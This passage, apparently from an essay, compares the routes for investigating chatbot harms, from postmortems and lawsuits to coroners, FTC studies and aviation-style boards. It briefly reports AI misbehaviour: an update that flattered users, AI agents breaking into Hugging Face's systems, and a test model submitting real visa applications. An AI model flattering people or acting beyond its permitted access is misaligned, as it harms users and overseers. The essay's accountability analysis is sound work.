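The technical explanation is unfinished too. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". To separate the effects of the three changes it named (feedback, memory and newer data), OpenAI could train eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measure how much each flatters people. Removing one change at a time would take fewer versions but could miss an effect that any two of the changes are enough to produce. OpenAI's account doesn't include such an experiment.

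Official investigators also leave gaps of this kind. Leveson complains that the Dutch investigators of the Moerdijk accident did not explain why the plant's control system gave operators so little help during a restart. But they did not work for Shell, whereas OpenAI was explaining its own decision.

### Who can investigate and what they can compel

| Route | What it can compel | What it can publish | Main weakness |
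|---|---|---|---|
| Company postmortem | The company's own staff and records | Whatever the company chooses | The company judges itself |
| Journalism | Nothing | What reporters can establish | Depends on leaks and willing witnesses |
| Lawsuit | Documents and sworn testimony | Filings, rulings and trial evidence, unless sealed | A settlement can end it early |
| Coroner's inquest (England and Wales) | Witnesses and documents | How someone died, and warnings about future deaths | One death at a time; weak reach abroad |
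| Federal Trade Commission study | Written answers from companies | A report without trade secrets | Slow |
| Incident database | Nothing | Summaries of public reports | Knows little about causes |
| Air-accident board | Evidence and testimony | Causes and recommendations | Cannot enforce its recommendations |

So far, the public has learned the most from investigators with the least formal power, such as reporters, who obtained Meta's chatbot standards and interviewed dozens of OpenAI employees. The parties in *Garcia* settled before a trial could test the evidence, but lawsuits that continue can uncover more. In a copyright case in November 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

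Coroners have rarely dealt with chatbots, but the inquest into the death of Molly Russell is a useful precedent. Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm on social media. Executives from Meta and Pinterest gave evidence in 2022, and the coroner found that the material had contributed to her death. A coroner may not rule on liability but must report a danger that could kill others, and whoever receives the report has 56 days to reply. Since 2023 the regulator Ofcom has been able to obtain information for coroners about a dead child's use of online services, though that law does not cover some chatbots.

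In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their chatbots that act as companions. The agency can do this without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, how they approve characters and how they make money from engagement. OpenAI's postmortem covered none of these subjects. But the agency's similar study of social media companies took almost four years, and at that pace it would publish its chatbot findings in 2029.

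The answers may also be hard to compare. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that there was no reproducible way to measure safety across deployed chatbots under identical conditions. If each company reports results from its own tests, the agency may learn how the companies work but not which product is safest.

Incident databases cover many more cases in much less depth. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, and they ask experts to infer the likely ones. The databases also miss incidents. Wang and colleagues found 20 entries with "agent" in the title in one of the two main databases and 16 in the other, but only six incidents were in both.

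### What existed by December 2026

Governments had begun to require or request incident reports, mostly with other dangers in mind. The OECD's definition of an incident, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so it can include harm from chatbots that work as intended. But reporting laws set narrower thresholds.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A user's slow decline over months of conversation is unlikely to meet California's threshold either. From July 2027, California's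 SB 243 will also require companion chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but these counts have the weakness seen in the Raine case.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real US government website. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Three federal agencies also published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training.

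An independent investigator is still only a proposal in the United States. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November on a bill in Congress prompted by a series of technology outages. An earlier board for cyber incidents had no power to compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. The new board would need that power and some protection from dismissal. Its remit would also need to include harm to users, since a board created because of outages might never examine a chatbot that was running without faults.

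Even the aviation model has weaknesses. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports that national agencies have not published enough of their accident reports. Published findings also do not always lead to action. After a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made 33 recommendations to the FAA. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board considered 11 of the FAA's responses inadequate. One of those responses concerned a warning system that, according to the board's chair, could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

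Airliner crashes are also rare and everyone notices them, whereas harm from chatbots may affect many people and go unnoticed. Stanton and colleagues considered the same problem for British roads, where about 1,700 people die each year. They suggested that an investigating body could examine the worst collisions and typical examples of recurring kinds. A chatbot investigator could likewise make a thorough study of one case in which a delusion grew over months, instead of spending a few hours on each of hundreds of complaints.

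### Private chats, missing models and variable replies

The most useful evidence about a chatbot failure is often very private. A full log may contain a dead person's confessions and the secrets of relatives who never agreed to share them. Removing names offers limited protection, because people who have told a chatbot their life story could still be identifiable from the details. An investigating body could read such logs in confidence and publish only what it needed to explain the harm. It could treat trade secrets the same way, which would make it harder for a company to cite them as a reason for refusing to show a mother her child's last messages.

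The model may no longer be available by the time anyone investigates. Outsiders can't test the withdrawn April update, and the researchers who replayed old conversations with GPT-4o lacked the original system prompt and memories. A rule could require companies to keep a working copy of every model they deploy, with its instructions and safeguards. Keeping a copy would cost little compared with training the model.

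Even with the right model, a replay may produce a different reply, because a chatbot normally chooses each word partly at random. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain message 2% of the time. An investigator who replayed the message 20 times would miss the problem about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and would need 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. If a company tries a message five times and gets five good replies, that is therefore very weak evidence that the model handles the message safely.

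Hindsight distorts how investigators judge people's decisions. CAST investigators avoid phrases such as "failure to" and "should have", and ask what each person knew and wanted at the time. This helps, but the investigators still know the outcome. A stricter check would give outside reviewers the pre-launch results for all five of GPT-4o's major updates, conceal what happened afterwards, and ask which updates they would have stopped. If they could not pick out the April update, the warning signs were weaker than they look now.

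### Learning and blame

The MIT course teaches that "blame is for the courts", because people who fear punishment hide what investigators need to know. Chatbot companies have reason to be careful about what they disclose, since a plaintiff's lawyer could read OpenAI's "wrong call" admission to a jury.

Aviation partly separates blame-free analysis of an accident from judgements about who was responsible. American courts do not admit the NTSB's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, but the parties can still use the facts its investigators collected. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record of events for AI agents that could similarly support both a blame-free analysis and a judgement about who was responsible and to what degree. For a chatbot, such a record would need to include the conversation and any changes to the model and its safeguards.

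Grieving families may reasonably find a blame-free inquiry hard to accept. CAST investigators assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. That is fair to assume of a tired air traffic controller, and probably of the engineers who added thumbs-up data to ChatGPT's training. It is harder to assume of the people at Meta who approved written rules allowing chatbots to flirt with children. Their decision may have made sense to them because romantic chatbots kept people using the product. CAST investigators can record that incentive and recommend changing it, but a court or legislature has to decide whether acting on it was acceptable.
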